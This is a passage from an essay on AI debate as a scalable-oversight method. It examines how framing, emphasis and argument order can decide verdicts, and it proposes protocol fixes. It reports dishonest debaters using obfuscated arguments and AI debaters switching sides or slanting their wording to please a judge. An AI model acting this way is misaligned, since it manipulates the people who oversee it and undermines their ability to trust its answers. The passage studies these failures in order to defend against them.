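### Emphasis and the first reasons to come to mind

Emphasis frames can have the same effect, though the reasoning is less tidy because the rival descriptions aren't equivalent. Suppose a family scores two choices for an elderly parent from 0 to 10. The nursing home gets 8 for safety and 3 for respecting the parent's wishes. Staying at home gets 4 and 8. If safety receives a share w of the weight, the nursing home comes out ahead when

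8w + 3(1 − w) > 4w + 8(1 − w),

which means when w is above 5/9, or about 56%. A family that has never had to set such a weight might find anything from 40% to 70% reasonable. A debater who talks about falls can push the weight toward the top of that range, and one who talks about the parent's garden and neighbors can push it toward the bottom. Both can be entirely truthful.

An emphasis frame can also give the family new information. If nobody had thought about medication errors, hearing about them is a good reason to reconsider how safe the parent would be at home. But the same speech can also make safety feel more important than it did before. An opponent can correct an exaggerated risk much more easily than an exaggerated weight on safety when the family hasn't settled how much weight to give it.

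The short form of debate makes this worse. The debaters follow a single line of argument, so one can win by finding a flaw in just one of the opponent's points. This makes sense for a proof, because one false step breaks it. But when a judge has to weigh several considerations, no single one settles the question, and the line the debaters follow affects which ones the judge is thinking about at the end.

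Irving and colleagues recognize a similar problem with arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence. They suggest requiring debaters to say how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. The equivalent for a value question would be requiring them to say how much weight each consideration deserves. But if a debater says safety deserves 60% of the weight, the opponent can't show that this is too much without already knowing how much the judge cares about safety.

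In their debates about detective stories, Liu and colleagues had each debater open with facts that favored its side, without interpreting them or accusing anyone. Every version of a debate used the same openings, so the experiment didn't measure how much they mattered. The researchers changed only the later speeches, for instance by adding professional-sounding jargon, and the pooled verdicts of 369 people shifted although the evidence in each story was the same. This only partly supports the argument here, because some of the speeches contained logical fallacies, which an opponent could have refuted, and the researchers kept only changes that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges.

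The order of arguments can also affect the verdict. If the first reasons the judge hears make others harder to think of, as query theory suggests, the first speaker could have an advantage even when both debaters argue equally well. Flipping a coin to decide who speaks first keeps this advantage from favoring either side on average, but the verdict in any one debate could still depend on who won the coin flip.

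### Claims that become true when someone makes them

A debater can also describe the judge instead of the options. In the vacation debate, Blue says that the judge prefers too hot to too cold. Let P(s) be the judge's preference after hearing statement s. Blue's statement is true afterwards if

P("you prefer heat") = heat.

For a judge who had never compared the two, it could also be the case that

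P("you prefer cold") = cold.

Each statement would then be true if a debater made it and the judge heard nothing to the contrary.

Asking the judge would confirm whichever claim the debater had made. The judge would be in much the same position as the students who accepted the suggestion that a poetry reading was a treat or a chore. To refute Blue, Red would need evidence from before the debate, for example that the judge had spent the last three winters skiing. Such evidence may exist for vacations, but probably not for a family deciding about a nursing home for the first time.

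If Red and Blue make opposite claims, the judge can't accept both, and the verdict depends on which one the judge finds more natural or hears at the right moment. Training debaters to predict judges accurately wouldn't prevent this, because a debater could correctly predict that the judge would accept its suggestion.

### The fixed answer in debate theory

Researchers have proved that some forms of debate lead to correct answers under certain conditions. The proofs assume that human judgment exists before the debate, which only has to draw on it.

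Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, set out to fix a weakness in the original theory, which allowed the honest debater unlimited computing power. They represent a task as a procedure M, which could be a plan in ordinary language that calls for human judgment at some steps. The human is an oracle, meaning a black box that takes a question and returns an answer:

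O: {0,1}^ℓ → {0,1}.

The question is a string of ℓ bits, and the answer is yes (1) or no (0). The correct answer is defined as whatever M would produce if O answered all of its questions. In one version, the first debater writes out every step of the procedure, the second points to a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step, so the number of human judgments stays the same however long the procedure is.

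A second version of the theory allows people to disagree with one another by treating each answer as a random draw with a fixed probability. The paper's example is a review of research on caffeine and learning, in which one debater leaves out a study and estimates that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in that study. If the other debater objects, human raters vote, and the first debater wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

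Framing differs from this kind of disagreement because "A saves 200 people" and "400 people die under A" are different strings, so O can respond to them differently and still be a fixed function. The theorem then guarantees that debate will reproduce the result of M with its questions worded in a particular way. If that wording favored option A, debate would efficiently reproduce the bias. Elsewhere in the paper, the first debater also writes the plan and its justification, which gives that debater some control over the wording.

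The second version includes a condition that limits how much small errors can change the result. If another oracle O′ gives answers whose probabilities differ from O's by at most ε, the probability that M says yes must change by less than Kε, where K is a constant that depends on the procedure. O′ could represent the same people answering under different wording. The wording of the disease problem moved answers by 50 percentage points, so if K is 2 or more, a change in wording could completely change the final result without violating the condition.

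Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that human judgment is fallible, and leave open whether debate would still work if the oracle answered some questions wrongly. Framing would be difficult to handle even then, because when two answers conflict, it may not be possible to say which is wrong. They also propose running debates after training without a human judge, and trusting the first system's answer unless the second points out a flaw. An answer with a slanted but accurate description might contain no flaw to point out.

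The 2025 paper deals with obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater divides an easy problem into parts so difficult that neither side can find the mistake. For example, Alice might argue that a large number is prime by dividing the smaller numbers into ranges and claiming that none contains a factor. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime, but Bob may have no practical way to find the range that contains a factor. In prover-estimator debate, Alice (the prover) breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob (the estimator) only has to estimate how likely each is to be true. Alice then chooses one to examine further, and earns a reward if she correctly predicts whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. At the end, the protocol compares his estimate with a human judgment.

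Bob's job is to match the judge's judgment, so he can't easily object to a slanted question. If Alice phrases a subclaim in terms of lives saved, and the judge would agree with it in that form, Bob does best to give it a high probability, even if he knows the judge would reject the same subclaim phrased in terms of deaths. If he protests by answering 50%, Alice says his estimate is too low, the judge agrees with the subclaim, and she earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 while Bob loses the same amount.

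The theorem covers yes-or-no questions for which a checkable proof of an answer exists only if that answer is correct. Asked whether A is better than B, the judge in the illustration would accept an argument about lives saved as a proof of "yes" and an argument about deaths as a proof of "no." Both answers can't be correct, so the theorem doesn't cover this question with this judge. A designer could make the theorem apply by having the judge accept only arguments about lives saved, but that choice of wording would determine the answer.

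Prover-estimator debate also needs Alice's argument to be stable if an honest Alice is to win. Suppose each subclaim has at most a probability ε of getting the wrong answer. The argument is ρ-stable if

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρε.

(The July 2026 revision corrected an error in the paper's original definition.) Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two-thirds of the studies do, then ρ is 4. For any share f above one half, the same reasoning gives ρ = f/(f − ½), so ρ rises to 51 when only 51% of the studies support the drug, because a small change in the subclaims can reverse a narrow majority.

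The stability requirement might help with close value questions. The protocol is designed to reject an unstable argument instead of risking a wrong answer, and declining to answer seems reasonable if the judge has no settled preference. But stability only concerns how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not how the judge's answer to a subclaim depends on its wording. If Alice's whole argument is the single subclaim that A is the better program, the argument is as stable as possible (ρ = 1), but rewording the subclaim can still reverse the conclusion.

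Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) are more explicit about these limits in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Theirs covers an AI system doing research inside an AI company, and they exclude questions that involve value judgments. They compare debate with an ideal process that would explore every possible argument and counterargument and ask simulated human judges to assess each path. They assume this process would mostly give true answers.

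That assumption requires people's systematic errors to be limited, since random errors should average out during training. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish. For a value question, the ideal process would explore some paths with outcomes described as lives saved and others with outcomes described as deaths. Exploring all of them would reveal the conflict, but someone would still need a rule for resolving it.

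The restriction to research questions doesn't remove framing altogether. Buhl and colleagues warn in a footnote that a research paper could contain true but subtly misleading claims or poor framings, and that a debate about whether the paper contains untrue claims might not catch them. They also worry that a debater could define a term differently in different parts of an argument. A judge who sees only the last disputed point might not notice the change.

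*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) replaces the two debaters with a single AI system but still treats human judgment as an oracle. Its account of recent work on the limits of debate includes the problem of obfuscated arguments, whose flaws are hard to find. Slanted wording is a different problem because it can change a verdict even when the arguments have no flaws.

The proofs are still correct, but they rely on a fixed human answer. That is a sensible approximation for a question such as whether a study had a control group, but a poor one for a preference that people form while answering.

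### What exposing a frame requires of the judge

The best defense of debate is that an opponent can weaken a description without refuting it. When A's debater says that 200 people will live, B's debater can reply that this also means 400 will die, and ask why the judge's answer should depend on the wording. Exposing the problem worked very well when Tversky and Kahneman showed people the combined outcomes of their gambles.

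For this to work, the judge has to see that the descriptions are equivalent. In the disease problem that takes only subtraction, but it could be harder with complicated risks. The judge also has to be willing to reconsider an answer that already feels right. When the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study saw both kinds of wording, their later answers moved toward their earlier ones. A judge who did the same would be more consistent, but would still rely on whichever description came first.

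Finally, the judge needs some other basis for choosing. In the gambling problem, one pair was better whether the person won or lost, so the judge could drop the misleading description and the right choice was obvious. But neither disease program is better in every outcome. If the judge tries to correct for loss aversion by changing the loss factor from 2.25 to 1, B still scores higher when the outcomes are described as deaths (about −186, against −195 for A), and A still scores higher when they are described as lives saved. If the judge also counts every life equally, both programs save an average of 200 people, so they tie exactly.

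In this example, exposing the frames removes the judge's reasons for choosing A or B without supplying another. If A saved 210 people for certain, a judge who counted every life equally would choose it under either description, and an honest debater could help the judge see why. A different judge might decide, after hearing both descriptions, that saving somebody for certain matters more than the chance of saving everyone. That preference could be new, but the judge could give a reason for it that doesn't depend on the wording.

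Irving and colleagues also want judges to reward debaters who admit ignorance and successfully defend the admission, so "your preference depends on the wording" could be a winning answer in the disease debate. That answer can win only if the judge can accept that a strong feeling about A may have come from the word "saved." But a judge who accepted such arguments too readily would end every close debate without an answer. Irving and colleagues point out that researchers would notice if debaters admitted ignorance so often that debate became useless. Researchers might not notice when a debater should have admitted ignorance but the opponent couldn't win by saying so.

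Emphasis frames are even harder for the judge because they stress different considerations, so an opponent can't show that they are equivalent. After one debater has talked about falls and the other about the garden and the neighbors, the family still has to decide how much each matters.

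## What experiments with AI debaters and judges show

Most debate experiments use questions with known answers, so that researchers can count how often the judge gets them right. They can't do this with value questions, but they can still check whether the verdict depends on which system argued for an answer, which one spoke last, or what values the judge holds.

### Debates with no correct answer

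Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, ran debates on questions with no agreed answer. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project after realizing that the military will probably use it for mass destruction. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns as debaters. A less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged every debate.

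The researchers asked each model every question several times and treated its most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and threw out any that a model answered inconsistently. This left 145 of the original 300 questions.

In one version of the experiment, models read a description of the judge before choosing which side to argue. The researchers wrote these descriptions so that the judge would probably disagree with the model's usual answer. For example, a model that put duty ahead of revenge might read about a vindictive judge drawn to vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side the judge would like, but rarely switched without a description. Having an opponent didn't reliably discourage switching. Claude and Gemini switched more often as consultants with no opponent than as debaters, but the two OpenAI models switched more often in debates.

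Debaters in Irving and colleagues' game also choose their own answers, so they too could start by picking whatever the judge already likes. Carro and colleagues' experiment can't show whether this would work, because the judge, Haiku, never saw the descriptions of the judge that the debaters were trying to please, and was told to be objective. Trying to please the described judge probably made the debaters lose some debates, since all four models won more often when they argued for their usual answers.

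Carro and colleagues take this last result as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A simpler explanation is that Haiku shared many of the debaters' views and preferred the side it already agreed with. Another of their results fits this explanation. They had a different model, GPT-5-chat, compare arguments without knowing who wrote them or what the writer believed. It tended to rate the arguments debaters made against their own usual answers as clearer, more relevant and better supported. The debaters therefore lost more often on the side where their arguments got better ratings. Haiku may have had different standards from GPT-5-chat, but its verdicts may also have depended little on the quality of the arguments.

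The researchers also compared two speaking orders. In a simultaneous debate, each debater writes each round's argument without seeing the other's. In a sequential debate, the second debater reads the first one's argument before replying, and speaks last. The second speaker won sequential debates more often than chance in five of the six pairings of models. Query theory would predict an advantage for the first speaker with a human judge, but it may not apply to an AI judge, which has the whole transcript available.

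But second speakers may have won partly because they were left with the answers Haiku preferred, rather than because they spoke second. The first speaker chose its side, often to suit the imaginary judge, and the second speaker had to take the other. When the researchers reversed which model went first, the new first speaker also chose with that judge in mind.

### A judge that keeps picking the same side

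The simultaneous debates avoid this problem because each pair of models debated every question twice, swapping sides the second time. Haiku also read each debate twice, with the order of the arguments swapped, so it gave 24 verdicts on each question. On average, 84.5% of them favored the same answer. A judge flipping a coin would score about 58%, because this measure counts whichever answer got more verdicts.

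The less popular answer got only 15.5% of the verdicts on average, which limits how often the choice of debater could have decided the outcome. If one model beats another whichever side it argues, each answer gets half of the verdicts, so this can have happened in at most 31% of the matchups. Skill mattered in some of them, since o3 won 80% of the time against Gemini and 61% against Claude after arguing both sides. In most matchups, though, even a strong debater couldn't win with both answers.

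That is evidence that debaters can't easily steer a verdict. However, Haiku may have been hard to steer because it had an answer before the debate and kept it. Carro and colleagues think its prior beliefs played a substantial role, but they didn't measure those beliefs. A judge that ignored both debaters would score 100% on this measure, and its verdicts would be no evidence that debate works.

In consultancy, where Haiku heard from only one system, its agreement with itself fell to 77.7%, even though chance agreement was higher in this condition (about 64%, because there were only eight verdicts per question). This suggests that one-sided arguments could sometimes change Haiku's verdict. In a debate, the two sides' arguments may partly cancel out and leave the judge with its original answer. That would be a good result if the judge had a settled preference, but if its original answer depended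 on the question's wording, the debate would leave that influence in place.

The questions also made stable verdicts more likely. Many had clear answers, such as whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications they don't have, or whether to joke about the height of a stranger who can't reach a supermarket shelf. The researchers needed to know what each model believed, so they threw out questions on which rewording led to inconsistent answers. This removed many of the questions where framing was most likely to matter. The 84.5% figure covers only the remaining questions, and Haiku received each of those with the same wording every time.

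### Changing what the judge cares about

If a judge's verdict depends mostly on the judge, then changing the judge's values should change the winner. Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, tested this with OpenAI's o4-mini. One copy argued about free will as an Empiricist, who relies on observation. Another argued as a Supernaturalist, whose case included an immaterial soul. A third copy judged each challenge and reply by giving both sides a score from 0 to 1 for logic (σ_L) and another for ethics (σ_E). Each side's total was

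σ = w_L σ_L + w_E σ_E, where w_L + w_E = 1.

A side won the exchange if its total was higher by at least a fixed margin; otherwise the exchange was unresolved. For ethics, the judge used deontology, which evaluates actions by duties and rules. Giovannelli and Kent ran ten debates at each of three weights, all starting from the same positions.

| Weight on ethics | Won by Empiricist | Won by Supernaturalist | Exchanges unresolved |
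|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 7.8% |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 11.8% |
| 1 | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 73.2% |

(The wins in the last row add up to 11, presumably because of a tie.)

As in the family's choice between a nursing home and staying at home, the winner changed with the judge's weights, even though the two sides made broadly the same arguments. The experiment shows how much a debater could gain by shifting those weights. It did not test whether debaters can shift them, because Giovannelli and Kent set the weights in advance.

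The reversal is also weaker than it looks from the number of wins. The debaters mostly made logical points, which gave a judge concerned only with ethics little to score, so it left nearly three-quarters of the exchanges unresolved. Under that judge, the Supernaturalist won most debates on points, but its average score was only 0.18 to the Empiricist's 0.07, on a scale from −1 to 1. Giovannelli and Kent also measured how strong each side's position was at the end of the debate. The Empiricist finished ahead when only logic counted (0.46 to 0.35), but the two sides tied at 0.52 when only ethics counted. All of these results come from debates on one topic, whether free will exists, and it isn't obvious that this is a value question.

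The Supernaturalist also seemed to adapt to its judge, but it may simply have collected evidence whenever someone challenged it. When only logic counted, it lost its arguments about the soul and was citing neuroscience by the final round. Giovannelli and Kent point to its stock of evidence, which grew from 2 items to an average of 8.7 under that judge. But the stock grew even more under the other two judges, to 11.2 with equal weights and 10.0 with ethics alone.

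### Factual debates with biased human judges

People also bring their own views to a debate. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 judges who held mainstream scientific views about COVID-19 and 34 who doubted them. The judges assessed factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued over the claim for three rounds and the judge could question them. In consultancy, a single copy argued for a randomly assigned side. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after each conversation.

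| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Skeptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |

Debate helped both groups. Its advantage over consultancy was large for mainstream judges, but too small to be statistically significant for skeptical ones.

Debate had an advantage over consultancy because fewer of the mainstream judges gave up answers that were already correct. They moved from the right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. They moved from a wrong answer to the right one in about 15% of sessions under both methods. We'd expect judges to keep more of their correct answers in debate if the opponent pointed out false or misleading claims.

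The consultancy results also show how persuasive even GPT-4o, now an old model, could be without an opponent. It changed the judge's mind in 51% of the 140 sessions where it argued for a false answer to a judge who had the right one, and in 75% of the 83 sessions where it argued for the right answer to a judge who had a false one. Arguing for the truth seems to have helped, though the comparison is rough because judges who start out right may know more. On a value question with agreed facts, neither answer has this advantage, and a consultant that could move half of its judges toward a false answer could presumably move many of them toward either answer.

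Judges who were unsure of their initial answer were easier for a lone consultant to mislead. Those with less than 40% confidence gave up 41% of their correct answers after consultancy, compared with 27% for those with more than 70% confidence. After a debate, the figures were 12% and 13%. The opposing debater seems to have protected unsure judges about as well as confident ones, which is encouraging for debates about facts.

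Rahman and colleagues could measure accuracy only because scientists had already checked the claims against journal articles. Suppose the same judges had debated whether a school should require masks. Debate might well have improved their beliefs about how much masks reduce infections, but whether the benefit is worth the children's discomfort is a value question. The researchers could have counted how often judges changed their minds, which mainstream judges did in 24.1% of the factual debates, but they could not have sorted the changes into good and bad ones.

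Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people who knew that an AI system was usually right. In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four hard questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. All could question a chatbot whose own answers were right for three of the four. Half first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers, which is close to a one-round debate. Their final accuracy was 73%, which was not significantly different from the other half's 69%. The chatbot alone scored 75%.

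Reading both sides made people less willing to follow the chatbot. They were also more accurate than the other group on questions the chatbot got wrong, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. But their stated probabilities were less accurate overall, because the chatbot was right 75% of the time and trusting it usually worked.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and then spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. One question asked for the Lojban translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral, and the two options differed by a single word, which participants could look up in a dictionary. Research gave them a good chance to catch mistakes like this, yet on average it left them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, including when the researchers paid them $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and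 colleagues suspect that people took any detail they could confirm as support for the whole answer. Some extra confidence was reasonable, since the participants knew the AI was usually right, but that doesn't explain why looking for evidence would make them surer of its mistakes.

A family who first heard an AI system recommend the nursing home could also look for reasons to agree. They would find plenty of true ones, just as they would if they looked for reasons to keep the parent at home. Recchia and colleagues warn that a judge who can guess an AI system's recommendation may lean toward it without hearing it.

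### AI judges and the wording of the question

Neither Rahman's nor Recchia's team varied the wording of a question between judges while keeping its meaning the same. Two other studies reworded choices for AI models, but without a debate. Their results bear on debate because developers may use AI models as judges, as Carro and Giovannelli did. Rahman and colleagues suggest that AI judges could supervise advanced systems. In their study, AI judges told to take on the backgrounds and beliefs of particular kinds of people got 78.5% of the COVID-19 claims right after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

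Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked 82 models to take part in an imaginary vote by everyone alive. In one version, anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies if fewer than half of people choose B. In the other, if more than half choose A, those who chose B die, and if more than half choose B, everyone survives. The rules are meant to be the same except in an exact tie. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the first wording and 68.8% with the second, with 1,640 trials of each. Mistral's models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while DeepSeek's only went from 25% to 35%.

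The two versions are equivalent only if the reader fills in what each leaves out. The first omits that everyone could survive, and the second omits that A is always safe. Mandel raised a similar objection to the disease problem. In a debate, an opponent could supply the missing half of the rules, so this experiment may overstate how much the wording would affect an AI judge who had heard both sides. Wang and Zhang also didn't test a neutral rewording, so some of the difference could come from the models' general sensitivity to small prompt changes.

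Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, did make this comparison. They recorded which option each model chose in dilemmas from ethics, medicine, law and personal relationships, then rewrote the dilemmas to push the model toward the other option, much as an opponent in a debate would. Some versions described the situation in terms of different values. Others stressed the immediate effects of one option and the distant effects of the other, or described one option more vividly. The table gives the share of decisions that changed, with the range across three small open models.

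| What changed | With the new framing | With plain rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 36–47% | 18–22% |
| Time horizon | 23–38% | 16–23% |
| Vividness | 9–17% | 11–19% |

Hwang and colleagues report that, on average, 28.6% of decisions changed when the framing changed. But about 18% changed with plain rewording, so only about 10 percentage points can be due to framing. Vivid descriptions had no more effect than plain rewording. Descriptions that appealed to different values had by far the largest effect, especially in moral dilemmas, where they changed 33 to 43% of decisions, compared with 12 to 14% for plain rewording.

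Not all of the changed decisions were near-ties. The researchers estimated each model's probability of choosing each option by sampling its answer repeatedly. With the value-based descriptions, 31 to 36% of decisions changed and had those probabilities shift by at least 15 percentage points, compared with 4 to 18% with plain rewording.

The value-based versions are closer to emphasis frames than to equivalence frames. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes either "a post unsafe for people" or "a contested idea raising an open debate." Hwang and colleagues count these as descriptions of the same facts, and an AI model that checked the rewritten dilemmas generally agreed that the facts hadn't changed. A reader could reasonably object that calling an idea contested drops the claim that it is harmful. But debaters can choose their words just as freely, and an opponent who challenged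 the word "contested" would have to argue about whether the post is harmful, which may be the question the judge was asked to decide.

The three models in the table are small and old, but Hwang and colleagues report the same pattern in larger and commercial models. They also tried several existing methods for making a model reason more objectively or consistently, including special instructions. None substantially reduced the effect, and some made it worse. Carro and colleagues' instruction to Haiku to be objective may therefore have done little to prevent the effect.

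One method did reduce the effect, by steering a model's internal calculations toward a stable set of values and away from its responses to time horizon and vividness. An AI judge adjusted this way would probably give more consistent verdicts. But Giovannelli and Kent's debates suggest that the winner could still depend on which values the judge was given, so whoever chose those values might determine the outcome of some debates in advance.

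## Debate rules that detect or reduce dependence on framing

A designer who doesn't want to choose the judge's values can change the rules of the debate instead. A rule might stop the description, the order or the reference point from influencing the verdict, let the opponent challenge them, or vary them to see whether the verdict changes. Most of the evidence for such rules comes from factual debates and from medicine, so how well they would work on value questions is partly a guess.

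### Simultaneous turns and swapped order

The simplest change is to make the turns simultaneous, so that neither debater can tailor a description to what the other has just said or get the last word. The judge still reads one argument first, but an experimenter can swap the order of the two arguments in each round and show them to another judge. Swapping doesn't work for sequential debates, as Carro and colleagues noted in 2025, because the second debater's argument replies to the first, so the experimenter has to run a new debate instead.

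Swapping the order of the arguments can reveal large effects. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had AI judges read simultaneous debates about science and technology in both orders. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side's argument came first and 42.4% when it came second, so its verdict changed with the order in at least 40.9% of the debates. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, showed no significant order effect. The small models favored the first argument, but the judge in the 2025 sequential debates tended to favor the second speaker. A designer therefore can't correct for order with a fixed adjustment.

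Speaking order may affect human judges too. In the detective debates run by Liu and colleagues, human judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and the same side always spoke first in a given story, so part of the gap could come from two of the stories being easier than the other two.

Such results suggest a precaution used in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), where AI judges read every transcript twice, once in each order. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that using both orders, which doubles the amount of judging, didn't significantly change average accuracy in its factual debates. Switching between simultaneous and sequential turns didn't either. The paper concludes that randomizing the order is enough.

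Randomizing is enough to get a fair average over thousands of training debates. But a family that holds a single debate about a nursing home needs to know whether a swap would have changed the verdict. Swapping is also more informative than randomizing when nobody knows the right answer, because two conflicting verdicts are still a warning.

With simultaneous turns, each debater can introduce a slanted description in the final round, when nobody can answer it. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of systems in which AI models argue with one another, notes that simultaneous turns reduce ordering bias but leave someone to reconcile conflicting or redundant contributions. In AI debate, the judge has to do this. A verdict that stays the same after a swap could still depend on the wording, since both versions use the same words.

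### Neutral and two-sided descriptions

The protocol could limit the effect of wording by opening with a neutral restatement of the options or by showing gains and losses side by side. In the disease problem, the judge would see a table with a column for each program and rows for how many people live and how many die.

Medicine has long used this approach in patient decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or websites that help people choose between treatments. In *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration*, Stacey and Volk (2021) list balanced information among the standards' 11 core areas. The standards also require an aid to describe the good and bad features of every option, according to *Deciding on the location for receiving parenteral antimicrobial therapy*, which presents an aid for patients who need antibiotics by drip or injection.

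Abhyankar, Volk and colleagues (2013), in *Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids*, reviewed what "balanced" means and whether anyone had measured it. They define a balanced aid as one that presents all the relevant options, including doing nothing where possible, and gives equal weight to positive and negative information. In six studies of aids with a side-by-side display, 71% to 96% of users called the aid balanced. In four other studies, 16% to 57% did. Two of those studies used aids without such a display, and the other two didn't make clear whether their aids had one. The studies tested different aids for different decisions, so the display may not explain the gap. More importantly, all of them measured whether users thought the aid was balanced, and a description can seem balanced while still affecting the choice.

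Studies suggest that showing people both framings of a choice doesn't always produce a neutral midpoint. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw both survival and mortality rates were about as inclined to choose surgery as people who saw only survival rates. By contrast, in a study discussed in *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials*, people who read about the benefits of joining a trial as both gains and losses responded much like those who read only about losses. According to the review, many of the statements in that study were vague, so it is weak evidence about the size of the effect.

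Giving the judge both numbers might not fully cancel the framing effects. Suppose the judge from the 600-lives illustration adds up the values under the two descriptions. The sure program leads by 13 on lives saved, and the gamble leads by 21 on deaths, so the gamble wins. The sure program would have to save at least 206 people to win, compared with 173 if the judge considered only lives saved and 222 if the judge considered only deaths. A judge who counted every life equally would switch at 200. The two-sided description therefore leaves a slight tilt toward the gamble, but much less tilt than either description alone.

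There may also be more than two descriptions to balance. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of a stroke from 2% to 1%. We could say that it halves the risk, lowers it by one percentage point, or prevents one stroke for every 100 people who take it. *What do we know about communicating risk?* reports a study in which patients with high blood pressure rarely refused treatment when they heard the relative reduction. Refusals rose to 23% when they heard the absolute reduction, 32% when they heard how many people would need treatment for one to benefit, and 56% when they heard a personal probability of benefit. Even with all four figures in a table, a judge might rely on whichever was easiest to understand.

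*Making the "Right" Health Care Decisions* suggests choosing the format that leads patients to choices that fit their own values. It cites two trials in which natural frequencies, such as "2 in 100 people", did well by this test. The trials used hypothetical decisions, and the test assumes researchers can measure a patient's values separately from the choice. If those values also form during questioning, a match between values and choice may only show that the same format influenced both.

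Even if the debate opens with a neutral table, the debater for the sure program can still spend every speech on the 200 survivors, so the protocol might need to repeat the table just before the judge decides. In a debate about a nursing home for a parent, somebody also has to choose the table's rows, and there is no neutral number of rows for safety or for the parent's wishes.

### Challenging a description

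A debater is well placed to notice when its opponent's description is slanted. Debaters can already complain about each other's wording, but the judge may treat the complaint as one more argument. The rules could instead allow a separate challenge, in which a debater stops the debate, offers another description of the same facts, and asks the judge to consider the disputed point under both. If the judge's answer stayed the same, the debate would continue. If it changed, neither debater could use that answer to support its case.

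This avoids the stalemate that would follow if the judge penalized both debaters for slanted wording. Instead, when a challenge succeeds, the judge learns which of their own answers not to rely on.

Some evidence suggests that judges who notice a slant are less swayed by it. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches in a biased style, left the other side's unchanged, and asked judges after their verdicts which side had argued in a biased way. The 88 judges who correctly named the manipulated side had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But judges may have been quicker to call a side biased if they had just voted against it. Only 30% of judges identified the manipulated side. A formal challenge from the opponent might raise that figure, because the opponents' unchanged speeches never mentioned the manipulation.

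An AI model could help check challenges. *JANUS* (2026), a study of slanted but factual writing by AI systems, used a separate model to compare sentences with neutral statements of the same facts. The model scored each sentence 1 if its wording favored an institution's goal, −1 if it worked against the goal, and 0 if it was neutral. This method could catch "only a handful of falls" or "a shocking number of falls", but it would help less with "200 saved" and "400 die" because the scorer needs a neutral statement to compare them with.

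The closest formal proposal comes from Irving (2025), who asks in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* how debate could tolerate a judge who is sometimes predictably wrong. Alice argues for a claim, and Bob tries to defeat it. Bob also gets a rule R that marks some of the judge's answers for rejection, and he can replace those answers with anything he likes, provided that

P(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε,

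where x is a question drawn from some distribution μ, and ε is the largest share of answers Bob may reject. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive errors in an ε share of the human answers.

The cap depends heavily on the choice of μ. People might answer 95% of ordinary questions reliably, but trained debaters could steer every debate toward the other 5%. Wei Dai, commenting on the post, asked how anyone could set ε without correct answers to compare the human ones with. Irving suggested checking some answers with larger expert teams, or raising ε until the system stopped being useful and then lowering it a little. Researchers can measure framing effects more directly by counting how many answers change when a question is described in an equivalent way, which they can do without knowing the correct answers.

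Another objection from the comments is that Bob could reject every answer relevant to one question while staying under the cap, because those answers are a tiny share of all possible answers. The disease debate is an extreme case, since the verdict depends on a single judgment about which program is better. If Bob could replace that judgment freely, Alice would lose even if the judge had a firm preference. A challenge to a description is safer because it succeeds only when the judge's answer changes.

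However, the same judge has to answer twice and may stick to the first answer, as the philosophers tested by Schwitzgebel and Cushman tended to do. A challenge can then fail even though the first description determined the judge's answer. Irving argues more broadly that if people are systematically biased, debate can fail even when the debaters play as intended, and that a protocol can protect against only some kinds of error.

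### Repeating the debate

The repeat test gives each description to a judge who hasn't seen the others. It doesn't try to make any one debate neutral. It works as follows:

1. Before any debate, write m descriptions of the options that state the same facts.
2. For each description, hold one debate with each answer presented first, which makes n = 2m debates. Use a new judge every time.
3. Count the verdicts for each answer.
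4. If at least n − 1 verdicts favor one answer, accept it. Otherwise, report the result as frame-dependent, along with the verdict under each description and order.

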